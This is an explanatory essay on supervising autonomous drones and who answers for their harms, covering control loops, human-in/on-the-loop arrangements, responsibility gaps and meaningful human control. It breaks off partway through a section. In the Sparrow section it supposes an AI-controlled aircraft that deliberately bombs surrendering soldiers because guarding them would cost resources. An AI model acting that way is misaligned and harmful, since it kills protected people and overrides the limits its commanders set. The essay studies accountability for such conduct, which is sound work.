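# Human supervision of autonomous drones and intelligent systems, and accountability for what they do

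## From flying a drone to supervising one

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, flies with no pilot on board. A person on the ground can steer it by hand, or computers can steer it while a person acts as supervisor, deciding where it should go, watching the flight and stepping in if something goes wrong. Similar jobs exist in power stations, factories, ships and spacecraft, where a machine runs itself most of the time but people are unwilling to leave it unattended. Supervision interests lawyers and philosophers as well as engineers, because a supervisor may have to answer for harm that a machine causes while nobody is steering it.

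A pilot who steers one drone constantly makes small adjustments, such as correcting course when wind pushes the aircraft sideways. This work occupies the pilot's eyes and hands until the drone lands. A supervisor may not touch a flight control during an entire shift, and instead reads maps and status displays and decides whether anything on them requires action.

Commercial drone pilots have begun to move from flying drones to supervising them. According to Blanks, in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, remote pilots at the delivery company Wing have no joystick or camera feed, and each oversees several flights at once from an office. United States rules for small drones allow a pilot only one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for another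 delivery company, Manna, took effect in August 2026 and lets one remote pilot run up to ten drones, including drones the pilot cannot see. The aircraft follow routes the company has planned in advance, with manual flight "as necessary", so the person the law still calls a pilot now mostly supervises.

### Supervisory control

Supervisory control, a term engineers used long before delivery drones existed, means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and intervening when needed, instead of steering it continuously. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine experts, traced the term to the management of people. Staff turn a manager's general directions into detailed actions, and they collect the details of what happened and summarize them for the manager. In supervisory control a computer does both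 jobs, and the more capable it is, the less the supervisor has to be involved.

In its strict sense, the term requires the computer to close a control loop. A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a device measures something, compares the measurement with a target and makes a correction, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The supervisor sets the starting conditions and adjusts the target from time to time, while the computer runs the cycle through its own sensors and motors. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming as the doors close automatically and presses a button to reopen them.

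Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five tasks. A drone that carries a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped can illustrate them.

1. Plan: decide what the computer should do automatically and when it should stop. For the defibrillator drone, this means choosing the area it will serve, the routes it may take and the weather that will keep it on the ground.
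2. Instruct: program the plan into the computer. The supervisor enters the address of the emergency and orders the launch.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make minor adjustments while it continues. The supervisor follows the drone's position and battery and perhaps lowers its speed.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic control to stop one task and start another, or to handle an emergency by hand. A helicopter approaches, and the supervisor orders the drone to land.
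5. Learn: draw on experience to plan better. If the last approach took the drone too close to a power line, the supervisor changes the route.

The tasks run at different speeds. The supervisor switches between monitoring and small adjustments at very short intervals, alternates more slowly between intervening and giving new instructions, and applies the lessons of experience to the next plan after a long delay. A later list published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has six functions, adding the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervention. This addition makes sense because an alarm may show that a drone is in trouble without showing why, and the right response usually depends on the cause.

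One person doesn't have to do all five. In a company with many aircraft, one team may plan the routes, software may turn each order into a flight, and the supervisor on duty may mostly monitor and intervene. That supervisor works with decisions other people made weeks earlier, which complicates any later dispute over fault.

Sheridan and Hennessy also recognized that nobody can be aware of everything that happens in a complex, partly autonomous system, and that even a supervisor with all the information might be unable to weigh it in time. They therefore wanted the system to present only the information needed for a decision, as clearly as possible. They also wanted it to draw attention to failures and to suggest courses of action or set out their likely results. A supervisor who depends on such help sees the machine only through its computer, so an error or omission in the display leaves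 the supervisor with a wrong or incomplete picture of the flight.

### Three control loops in one aircraft

A drone in flight depends on several nested control loops. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) distinguished three in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* ("UAV" stands for unmanned aerial vehicle).

The innermost loop is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable from moment to moment within aerodynamic limits. The next loop is navigation, which involves reaching each point on the route, arriving on time and keeping out of forbidden airspace. The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload, which is whatever the aircraft carries, such as a camera, a parcel or a weapon. Someone has to interpret what the sensors pick up and decide what the flight should achieve next. Cummings and colleagues judged in 2007 that automation could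 not in general do this kind of reasoning, which draws on judgment and experience. An intermittent check on the aircraft's condition, including its engine and radio link, runs alongside all three loops.

The outer loops depend on the inner ones. A drone must stay in the air to follow its route, and it must follow its route to reach the bridge it is meant to inspect. The operator must therefore deal with problems in an inner loop first, and flying by hand takes so much attention that little is left for the route or the mission. Cummings and colleagues linked numerous crashes of the Predator, an American military drone, to crews who got these priorities wrong, even though each crew had only one aircraft to look after.

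One person cannot steer two drones by hand at the same time. Decisions in the outermost loop come less often and can sometimes wait, so a person can deal with one aircraft and then the next. One person can therefore oversee several drones only by working mainly in the outermost loop and leaving routine flight control and navigation to automation. The supervisor can still work in an inner loop when a particular drone needs help, provided the others do not need attention in the meantime.

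*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system whose design follows this reasoning closely. Supervisors wear a headset that shows a three-dimensional model of a city in mixed reality, and use it to oversee simulated drones that inspect buildings. The system has three modes. In autonomous inspection, the software flies and navigates. In route planning, the supervisor edits the points a drone will pass through. In manual control, the supervisor flies one drone at a time with two sticks and a camera view. The other drones carry on by themselves, and when a serious problem arises they resolve the conflict between routes, return home or hold their position.

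Even outer-loop work varies in how demanding it is. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) found in simulator studies with experienced military drone crews that one person could efficiently supervise up to 15 aircraft when monitoring their health and status, but only three when also managing missions and payloads. The number of drones a person oversees is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which decisions that person makes about them.

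### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of law and policy use the word "loop" more loosely, for the whole process that leads to a decision or an action. The usual labels describe a person's position relative to that process. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines three such positions, and the defibrillator drone can operate with a person in any of them.

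With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person before continuing. The drone arrives above the patient's garden and hovers. It is not allowed to lower the defibrillator until the supervisor has looked at the camera image and approved.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a delivery drone starts to lower its load as soon as it arrives, and the delivery goes ahead unless the supervisor halts the winch. The flight itself worked this way in a British trial reported in *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response*. The drone flew autonomously to a simulated cardiac arrest, and a pilot at another site could intervene.

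When a human is out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. The drone flies out and lowers the defibrillator with no working connection to a supervisor. A designer may choose this arrangement, but it can also arise when a drone's radio link fails. In that case, the FAA waiver for Manna requires the aircraft to follow a predetermined route to regain the link and, if that fails, to carry out a procedure the company has described beforehand. While the link is down, the drone's behavior depends on what people decided before take-off.

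Under what engineers often call management by consent, a drone acts only after its supervisor approves, so a person supervising many drones can delay them all. Under what they often call management by exception, the drone acts unless the supervisor objects. This saves the supervisor work, but any action they fail to notice goes ahead.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using these labels to evaluate artificial intelligence, partly because a person's position depends on how one draws the loop. One example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. If the loop includes steering and deciding when to switch the system on, the driver is in the loop. If it includes only managing speed and distance, the driver is watching the system work and is therefore on the loop. People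 disagree about drones in the same way. Some would say that a person who orders a launch is in the loop for everything that follows, whereas Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

Much of this confusion goes away if "autonomous" describes one function at a time. Scharre and Horowitz hold that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without saying which task it performs alone. A so-called autonomous car may drive itself across a city, but a person still chooses the destination. Autonomy in this sense does not require a sophisticated machine. A toaster and a landmine both use simple mechanical switches and work without a person once they are active, but only the landmine is a concern, because of the task it performs.

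One drone can therefore combine several arrangements. It may keep itself level with no human involvement, follow its route while a supervisor watches, and need a person's approval before it releases its load. An archived pilot manual from the delivery company DroneUp describes such an approval step. Once the aircraft is in position, the pilot checks for warnings, looks at the video to confirm that nothing obstructs the delivery area, announces "clear for delivery" to the crew and selects a button marked "Start Delivery". If the area is not clear, the pilot sends the drone home. If a company described the whole aircraft only as "autonomous" or "human-controlled", people below it would not know whether a person has to approve the release.

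DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no standard for the quality of a person's involvement, and sorting by function does not fix this. A pilot who studies the video for ten seconds and one who presses the button out of habit both count as "in the loop".

### Responsibility, liability and accountability

When a supervised drone causes harm, the question "who is responsible?" can mean several things. Many writers separate the meanings with a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which *What's my role?* (2024) applies to safety-critical systems that use AI. The answer can vary widely with the meaning, as an invented accident shows. A technician notices that the cable of a drone's winch has frayed but signs it off as sound. On the next delivery the cable snaps, and the parcel smashes the windscreen of a parked car. The supervisor on duty had no warning and no time to react.

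Causal responsibility concerns what caused the damage, in this case the worn cable and the technician's decision to pass it. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. The technician does, because they knew of the danger and could have acted on it. The supervisor was part of the operation but did nothing blameworthy. Legal liability concerns who must pay or face a penalty. A court may well order the technician's employer to pay for the windscreen even if its managers did everything properly. Accountability concerns who must explain what happened and bear the consequences. In this company that might be the head of flight operations, who has to answer to the regulator for the failed inspection and may lose the post over it.

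Hart's scheme also includes role responsibility, the duties that come with a job. Only the technician, whose role was to inspect the cable, failed in a duty. The supervisor's role was to watch the flight and stop it if it became unsafe.

Writers disagree about some of the boundaries between kinds of responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats causal responsibility as a necessary condition of legal liability, while *What's my role?* allows that a party can be vicariously responsible (responsible for another's conduct) without having contributed to the harm. The meaning of "accountability" also varies. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats it as a form of moral responsibility, in which someone is open to moral sanction for an outcome, and distinguishes it from merely being the outcome's author. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as *Bad,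 mad, and cooked* (2022) summarizes it, also treats who is accountable or answerable as a question of moral responsibility. Regulators need a narrower and more practical sense, because they want to know in advance which person will have to explain anything that goes wrong.

A drone can cause damage and have tasks, but according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so it cannot have legal or moral duties. Blame, liability and accountability therefore have to fall on people and organizations. An accountability gap exists when someone ought to answer for a harm but no one can fairly or practically be made to.

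Assigning a person to supervise the machine is a common way to prevent such a gap, and it raises three questions. Why should supervising a machine make someone accountable for actions they did not choose? What must supervisors know, see and be able to do before it is fair to hold them accountable? How many machines can one person effectively supervise?

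## What an accountability gap is, and how supervision is meant to close it

The case for appointing supervisors starts from the worry that, without them, nobody could fairly be held accountable for what an autonomous machine does. Ordinary machines rarely raise this worry. As Matthias explained in *The responsibility gap* (2004), the manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and anyone who uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, people who burn down their house with an ordinary candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

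This division depends on control. Matthias held that it is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between different actions. An instruction manual gives users control because it lets them predict what the machine will do.

Machines that learn are less predictable. One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts that adjust themselves to the traffic in an office tower. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since it installed them, so it could neither predict nor prevent the wait. Nobody in the building gave a command that caused it. The programmers may not have made a mistake either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve. If the system uses a neural network,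 nobody can read what it has learned, so people can only test it and watch what it does.

Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, no one has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and he called this the responsibility gap. Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he thought that was unrealistic. His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery. A manufacturer that freezes the software before sale can at least test the exact version people will use, although no test covers every situation the machine will meet.

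### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine does this deliberately, not through a targeting error, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

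Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. And a machine that learns from experience will eventually do things its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

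Armies usually prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who fires a long-range gun accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow agreed that this works for a weapon that is merely unreliable. But if the weapon chooses its own targets, the officer's orders no longer determine whom it attacks, and blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon decides more for itself.

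The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that would give us cause for remorse if the offender turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers.

Sparrow thought a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. In his view, taking responsibility for killing an enemy is the least respect one can show them, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He judged it unethical to use autonomous weapons because either no one answers to the victims, or an officer takes the blame for something they did not control. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full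 responsibility for them.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that this picture is incoherent, because a weapon that made genuine decisions would bear some responsibility for them. It attributes the weapon's apparent decisions to the combined work of the many people who made and deployed it. The example of child soldiers suggests that an agent can decide without being fully responsible, but it does not show that a machine can. Matthias's argument avoids this dispute because it requires only that nobody could predict or control what the machine did, whether or not the machine decided anything.

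### Several gaps under one name

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that writers on responsibility gaps have treated several different problems as one. A hypothetical accident helps to separate them. A city's ambulance service flies defibrillator drones whose software has learned to choose landing spots. One drone mistakes the glass roof of a greenhouse for a patio, crashes through it and injures the gardener inside.

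A culpability gap exists if no one deserves blame, perhaps because the engineers, the ambulance service and the supervisor all took reasonable care and none of them could have predicted the mistake. This is the gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow. A moral accountability gap exists if the people involved cannot explain to the gardener, or to one another, why the drone chose the roof. A public accountability gap exists if a public body cannot explain its actions to citizens. For example, the ambulance service might refer the city council to a contractor that keeps its software secret.

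An active responsibility gap arises before anything goes wrong, when people who design or use a machine do not recognize their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Here the engineers may have assumed that the supervisor was responsible for safe landings, while the supervisor assumed that the engineers had taken care of them.

Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that long before machines could learn, large organizations were causing harm for which no individual was clearly to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Closing one gap may leave the others open. An insurance scheme that pays the gardener regardless of who was at fault covers the medical bills but doesn't explain why the injury happened.

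Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes that many writers say "accountability gap" when they mean that no one is to blame. She uses "accountability" to mean a duty to explain oneself to a body that can pass judgment, and it can fail at three levels. At the technical level, people cannot get information about the machine's decisions. At the socio-technical level, the information is available and an expert could interpret it, but the people running the machine lack the skill or motivation to do so. At the governance level, no institution presses anyone to explain.

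A supervisor would help with some of these failures more than others. Appointing one helps most with active responsibility, because someone now has the job of preventing harm. It does nothing about the technical gap. If the drone keeps no record of why it chose the roof, the supervisor can report the choice but not the reason. At the governance level, the benefit depends on whether anyone questions the supervisor or the company behind them. Matthias has come to stress this level, telling The Irish Times in a 2023 interview that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

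Autonomous weapons raise further legal difficulties. States taking part in United Nations talks on these weapons have agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine. In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, Boulanin and Bo (2023) asked how investigators would identify the person who should be held accountable. They describe four difficulties across their three lessons for regulators.

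First, states disagree about what international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, requires of people who use these weapons, so it may be unclear whether anyone broke it. Second, what counts as fault is unsettled. A court might have to decide whether someone who expected an attack to harm civilians and failed to suspend it had deliberately attacked them. Third, a weapon's behavior depends on its surroundings and on many people's actions at different times, which makes it hard to trace a death to one person's conduct. Fourth, it may be unclear why software based on machine learning selected a target, so investigators may be unable to tell a technical failure from unlawful use.

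The British government believes the law has no gap because existing law already covers weapons with autonomous functions. Its statement is reproduced in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, part of a training tool for people who develop military AI. But a law can apply to a weapon and still leave people unsure what it requires of them. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* argues that existing rules remain valid but are hard to apply when a weapon's effects are unpredictable and its decisions are opaque. A report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2022), treats the responsibility of states as a separate legal framework that complements the prosecution of individuals.

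### The argument for a supervisor

Supervision offers a simpler answer, which is to put a person where the gap would otherwise be. While writing his paper, Sparrow contacted the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a project that aimed to build a largely robotic force. The manager was quick to insist that a human would approve any decision to open fire. People who give such assurances seldom spell out the reasoning, but it appears to run like this:

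1. When a machine does serious harm, someone should answer for it.
2. The machine cannot answer for it.
3. It is fair to make people answer only for what they could foresee and influence.
4. A supervisor can foresee and influence what the machine does.
5. Appointing a supervisor therefore closes the gap.

This argument leaves out the duty to prevent the accident. A neighbor who saw the drone heading for the greenhouse might have been able to warn the gardener, but preventing drone accidents is the supervisor's job, not the neighbor's. This duty is the role responsibility described earlier. To answer for the accident, a person needs both the duty to prevent it and the ability to do so. A company can create the duty by appointing someone, but the appointment doesn't give that person the ability.

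The premise that a supervisor can foresee and influence what the machine does therefore depends more directly than the others on facts about human performance. It may hold for a person watching one slow drone in clear weather but not for the same person watching twenty. The other premises are mainly about morality and law, although one objection to the first premise also relies on comparing human and machine errors.

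Few people dispute that today's machines cannot answer for harm. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes a case for punishing them, and a 2017 European Parliament resolution raised the idea of making robots legal persons, which could help victims get compensation. The gardener would not learn from either measure why the accident happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that legal personhood for machines could draw attention away from the people whose job is to prevent accidents.

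### Whether someone must always answer

The premise that someone should answer for serious harm is too strong if it covers every accident. Matthias himself described a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Sparrow also accepted that no one can justly be held responsible for some accidents in war, but he objected to weapons that would make such cases typical.

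The philosopher John Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), he presented Sparrow's argument as the classic statement of the problem. In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argued that some choices wrong somebody whatever one decides, and that making them is a heavy burden. For example, a dispatcher with only one drone might receive two calls about cardiac arrests. A machine could make the choice and spare the dispatcher the guilt, but only if nobody then looks for a human to blame.

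The usual reply is that a gap may relieve the person who would have decided at the expense of the family that lost out. Danaher's argument also covers only tragic choices, and the greenhouse crash did not involve one. Even in the dispatcher's case, someone had to write the rule the machine uses to choose between patients, and the family can ask that person for reasons without accusing them of wrongdoing. Danaher therefore gives a good reason to tolerate some gaps in culpability, but a much weaker reason to tolerate gaps in explanation.

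Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarize a different defense of gaps, by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. We accept that bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept autonomous machines on similar terms, provided the machines reduce the total risk, keep each person's risk to a minimum and fail as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they doubt that anyone yet knows what reasonable care means for a machine whose behavior its makers cannot predict. They also fear that engineers would end up setting the standard by which others judge them. Both objections concern how society would choose which gaps to accept, and a regulator that set the standard openly, after hearing from the people at risk, could meet much of the concern about engineers.

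In war, human mistakes often go unpunished too. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that this weakens the case against autonomous weapons. A soldier commits no crime by attacking a civilian vehicle honestly mistaken for an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Accountability gaps created by autonomous weapons should therefore concern us only if they are larger than existing ones. Heller expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do. If so, the total number of deaths for which no one is held accountable might fall.

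In the 2025 reply *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* ("AWS" means autonomous weapon systems), Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but denies that it is inevitable. The law on war crimes mainly targets intended harm, and governments often lack the will to pursue unintended harm. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility is lost after a strike: the person who prepared the target felt pressured by the commander, the commander trusted the information, and everyone can conclude that someone else was at fault.

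Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and a machine's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a real battlefield. Human error also can't always be separated from machine error, because people label the data a machine learns from, and the machine then shapes what people believe about a target.

Bo's point about missing data is the stronger one, though it also makes it hard to show that autonomous weapons would enlarge the gap. Heller claims only that the new weapons need not make the gap worse, so showing that the present gap is bad does not refute him. His examples also point to a limit of supervision. If a supervisor approves an attack because of an honest mistake, the law may excuse the supervisor just as it excuses the soldier. In that case no one would answer for the resulting deaths, even though a person made the mistake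 rather than a machine.

### Answering for what one does not control

Several critics deny that the gap exists, mostly because they think Matthias and Sparrow require too much control for responsibility. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Besides blaming people, we ask them to explain themselves, make amends or change their ways, often when they had little control over what happened. For example, parents apologize and pay when their child breaks a window.

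Tigard's argument is good for explanations and repairs but works less well for punishment, where Matthias's concern about injustice is strongest. It is reasonable to ask a supervisor to explain a crash they could not have prevented, but not to dismiss or imprison them for it. The argument may therefore close an accountability gap but leave a culpability gap open.

Other critics think military commanders already answer for their weapons. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander who could have kept the weapon on the ground had some control over the outcome, even if they didn't choose the target. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what.

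Human Rights Watch (2015) had objected to blaming commanders before either Tigard or Himmelreich wrote. A commander would not always have reason, or enough technical knowledge, to expect a fully autonomous weapon to commit a particular unlawful act. Deciding whether to launch also gives the commander only coarse control over what the weapon does. If every test suggested that the weapon was safe, a commander who used it took a reasonable risk and may have done nothing wrong. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a commander who knew the weapon was unpredictable, and had enough knowledge and training, can deserve blame for deploying it if it unlawfully kills civilians.

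Dogs are a harder case, because a handler answers for an animal that no one fully controls. The philosopher Deane Baker makes the comparison in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, and the British training tool develops it. If a military dog attacks the wrong person, the handler or owner is accountable, and investigators may also question the trainer or even the breeder. The authorities may destroy the dog to protect the public rather than to punish the animal. Handlers can limit the danger by keeping the dog in a walled yard or on a short leash, just as a company can restrict where a drone flies.

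No handler can foresee every bite. If it is still fair to hold the handler accountable, then people can be accountable without foreseeing the exact harm, as long as they understood the kind of danger and had reasonable means to contain it. This requirement is weaker and more plausible than the one in the argument for supervision.

It is less clear whether drone supervisors meet even the weaker requirement. A handler typically works with one dog, knows its habits and can feel it pull on the leash. In the training tool's second example, which is closer to a supervisor's position, someone looks after a new neighbor's dog with only a note about its meals and favorite toy. If the dog bites a postman, the sitter is accountable, but so is the owner, who forgot to mention that it dislikes postmen. A supervisor who did not choose the software and starts a shift with ten drones in the air is like a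 sitter with ten unfamiliar dogs in ten different parks. If engineers knew that the drones sometimes mistook glass for paving and told no one, they should share the blame for the greenhouse.

The dog comparison also complicates the case for supervisors. If understanding the general danger is enough to make someone accountable, the manager who decided to use the drones can already answer for the accident. Live supervision might then make the flights safer, but accountability would not require it. If a person must instead be able to foresee and stop the particular act, the manager usually cannot. A supervisor might fill that gap, but only if they could actually have foreseen and prevented the accident.

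### What a supervisor could see and stop

Matthias doubted that supervisors could do this for many machines. Some machines have information that the person lacks, as a car's navigation computer does. Others work too fast or handle too many variables for a person to control them as they run, and his example was the computers in nuclear power plants. He also saw an economic problem with supervising a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. A human expert could check every diagnosis, but if enough experts were available, nobody would need the machine.

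This last argument is weaker than it seems, because checking can be much easier than doing. A supervisor who cannot plan a route as well as the drone's computer may still notice that the drone is descending onto a greenhouse. One person may also be able to check several drones, so supervision can require fewer people than flying each drone by hand. Assigning more drones to each person saves more labor but leaves less attention for each drone. Experiments are needed to determine how far labor savings and attention can be balanced.

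Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid his dilemma for some time, but he expected armies to abandon that approval. Air combat was becoming so fast that humans might soon be unable to decide in time. Supervision also depends on a radio link, which an enemy can attack. Once one country had weapons that could fight without approval, others would have a strong incentive to copy it. These pressures are much weaker in civilian work. No enemy forces a delivery company to react within a fraction of a second, and a drone can often hover or return home while someone decides what to do. But the drone can still lose its link, and the cost of supervision creates pressure to reduce it.

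Even when a supervisor has time to think, dependence on the display complicates blame. Sparrow described fighter pilots whose displays use artificial intelligence to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, the pilot made the final decision but based it on the machine's classification. The same applies to a drone supervisor whose screen labels a glass roof "clear".

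In her reply to Heller, Bo expects that as people move into supervisory roles, their main fault will be an omission, the failure to supervise properly. She expects the legal test to be whether they could foresee and understand the risk. Supervisors would thus answer for their own conduct, and the machine's actions would matter mainly as evidence of what they missed. So if a supervisor watches carefully and acts sensibly but still fails to prevent an accident, the culpability gap remains.

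Some oversight can take place before and after a flight, when people are not under time pressure. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) proposes a framework for military surveillance drones that relies on what people can observe at those times and does not require anyone to understand the drone's internal workings. Such checks can establish whether the drone kept to its limits and who approved those limits, but they cannot stop an accident in progress.

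### From a named person to an answer

An accountability gap can also be practical, when someone could fairly be held responsible but no one does so. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard have proposed that armies use autonomous weapons if the weapons are non-lethal and someone knowingly accepts moral responsibility in advance for their unpredictable actions. They call this a "moral gambit" and would support it with audits and a process for correcting mistakes. It goes further than supervision because the person accepts responsibility even for what they could not foresee.

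Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armies would enforce such a promise. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon admitted the strike was a tragic mistake, but its investigation found no violation of law. Two senior commanders recommended that no one be punished, and the defense secretary agreed. Chomanski also cites Amnesty International's finding that commanders in the American military justice system decide whether a case goes to trial, even when their own judgment may be in question.

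The Kabul case is more troubling for the argument because it involved no autonomous weapon. People chose the target, yet nobody was punished. However, Chomanski's evidence is mostly American and military, and a civilian drone company may face a regulator or court independent of its managers.

*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* suggests asking whether using a technology makes it more or less likely that anyone in the organization will have to answer for harm, which is a broader test than whether there is a human in the loop. By this test, appointing a supervisor can make matters worse, because engineers and managers may escape questions once there is someone else to blame. Aviation studies cited by Bo found that blame for accidents stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in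 this position a moral crumple zone.

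## When a supervisor has control and when only the blame

A supervisor may have a screen and a stop button, and be named in the company's safety plan, yet still be unable to prevent an accident. We need a definition of control to distinguish real control from apparent control. The best-known definition grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Many governments and scholars accepted the phrase before anyone had settled what it required.

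Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to supply the missing theory of such control. They started from the premise that being in the loop does not guarantee control, because a person may have too little information or too few options, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for ordinary human actions. They held that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is also their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. The adapted theory treats a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turns the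 two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. Take the ambulance service's defibrillator drone, whose software chooses its own landing spots. One reason that matters is to avoid hurting people on the ground, so the software should satisfy two statements:

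- If a spot were unsafe, the software would not treat it as safe.
- If a spot were safe, the software would treat it as safe.

The drone must also act on the answer, and its behavior must change if people's reasons change. If the ambulance service decided to keep drones away from school playgrounds, the drone would have to stay away from them.

A good record does not prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. A drone might likewise land safely a thousand times by picking flat, evenly lit surfaces, most of which are patios, and then land on a greenhouse. No system will be right every time, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

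Changes to the physical environment can improve tracking, as can better software. Separate lanes can keep automated cars away from pedestrians they cannot handle, and a city could restrict its drones to landing on marked pads.

The relevant reasons can belong to people other than the supervisor. A drone that does not carry out an order to fly near an airport can still be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the reasons of the people who closed that airspace. The reasons can also be bad ones. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, and it does what the commander wants, both conditions hold and the commander is culpable.

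Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably blame or question them for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

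Suppose an engineer knows that the drone's software confuses glass with paving, but thinks only the ambulance service is responsible for landings. The supervisor expects to answer for bad landings, but has never heard about the problem with glass and trusts the software. Nobody both knows about the problem and feels responsible for landings, so the drone fails the tracing condition. Training the supervisor to recognize glass roofs would fix this, as would making the engineer answerable for where the drone lands.

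The second remedy shows that a drone can pass the tracing test because of an engineer in another city, even when the supervisor on duty understands very little. The two conditions therefore establish whether people control the system, but not whether this supervisor does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this problem by giving users a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make such checks feasible. A supervisor who skips an easy check shares responsibility for the result, but one who could not have made the check does not.

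### Four conditions for the person on duty

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if that person has four things.

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. To have it, the drone's supervisor needs a command that stops the landing. A button that does nothing, or a report that nobody reads, is a pseudo-option.

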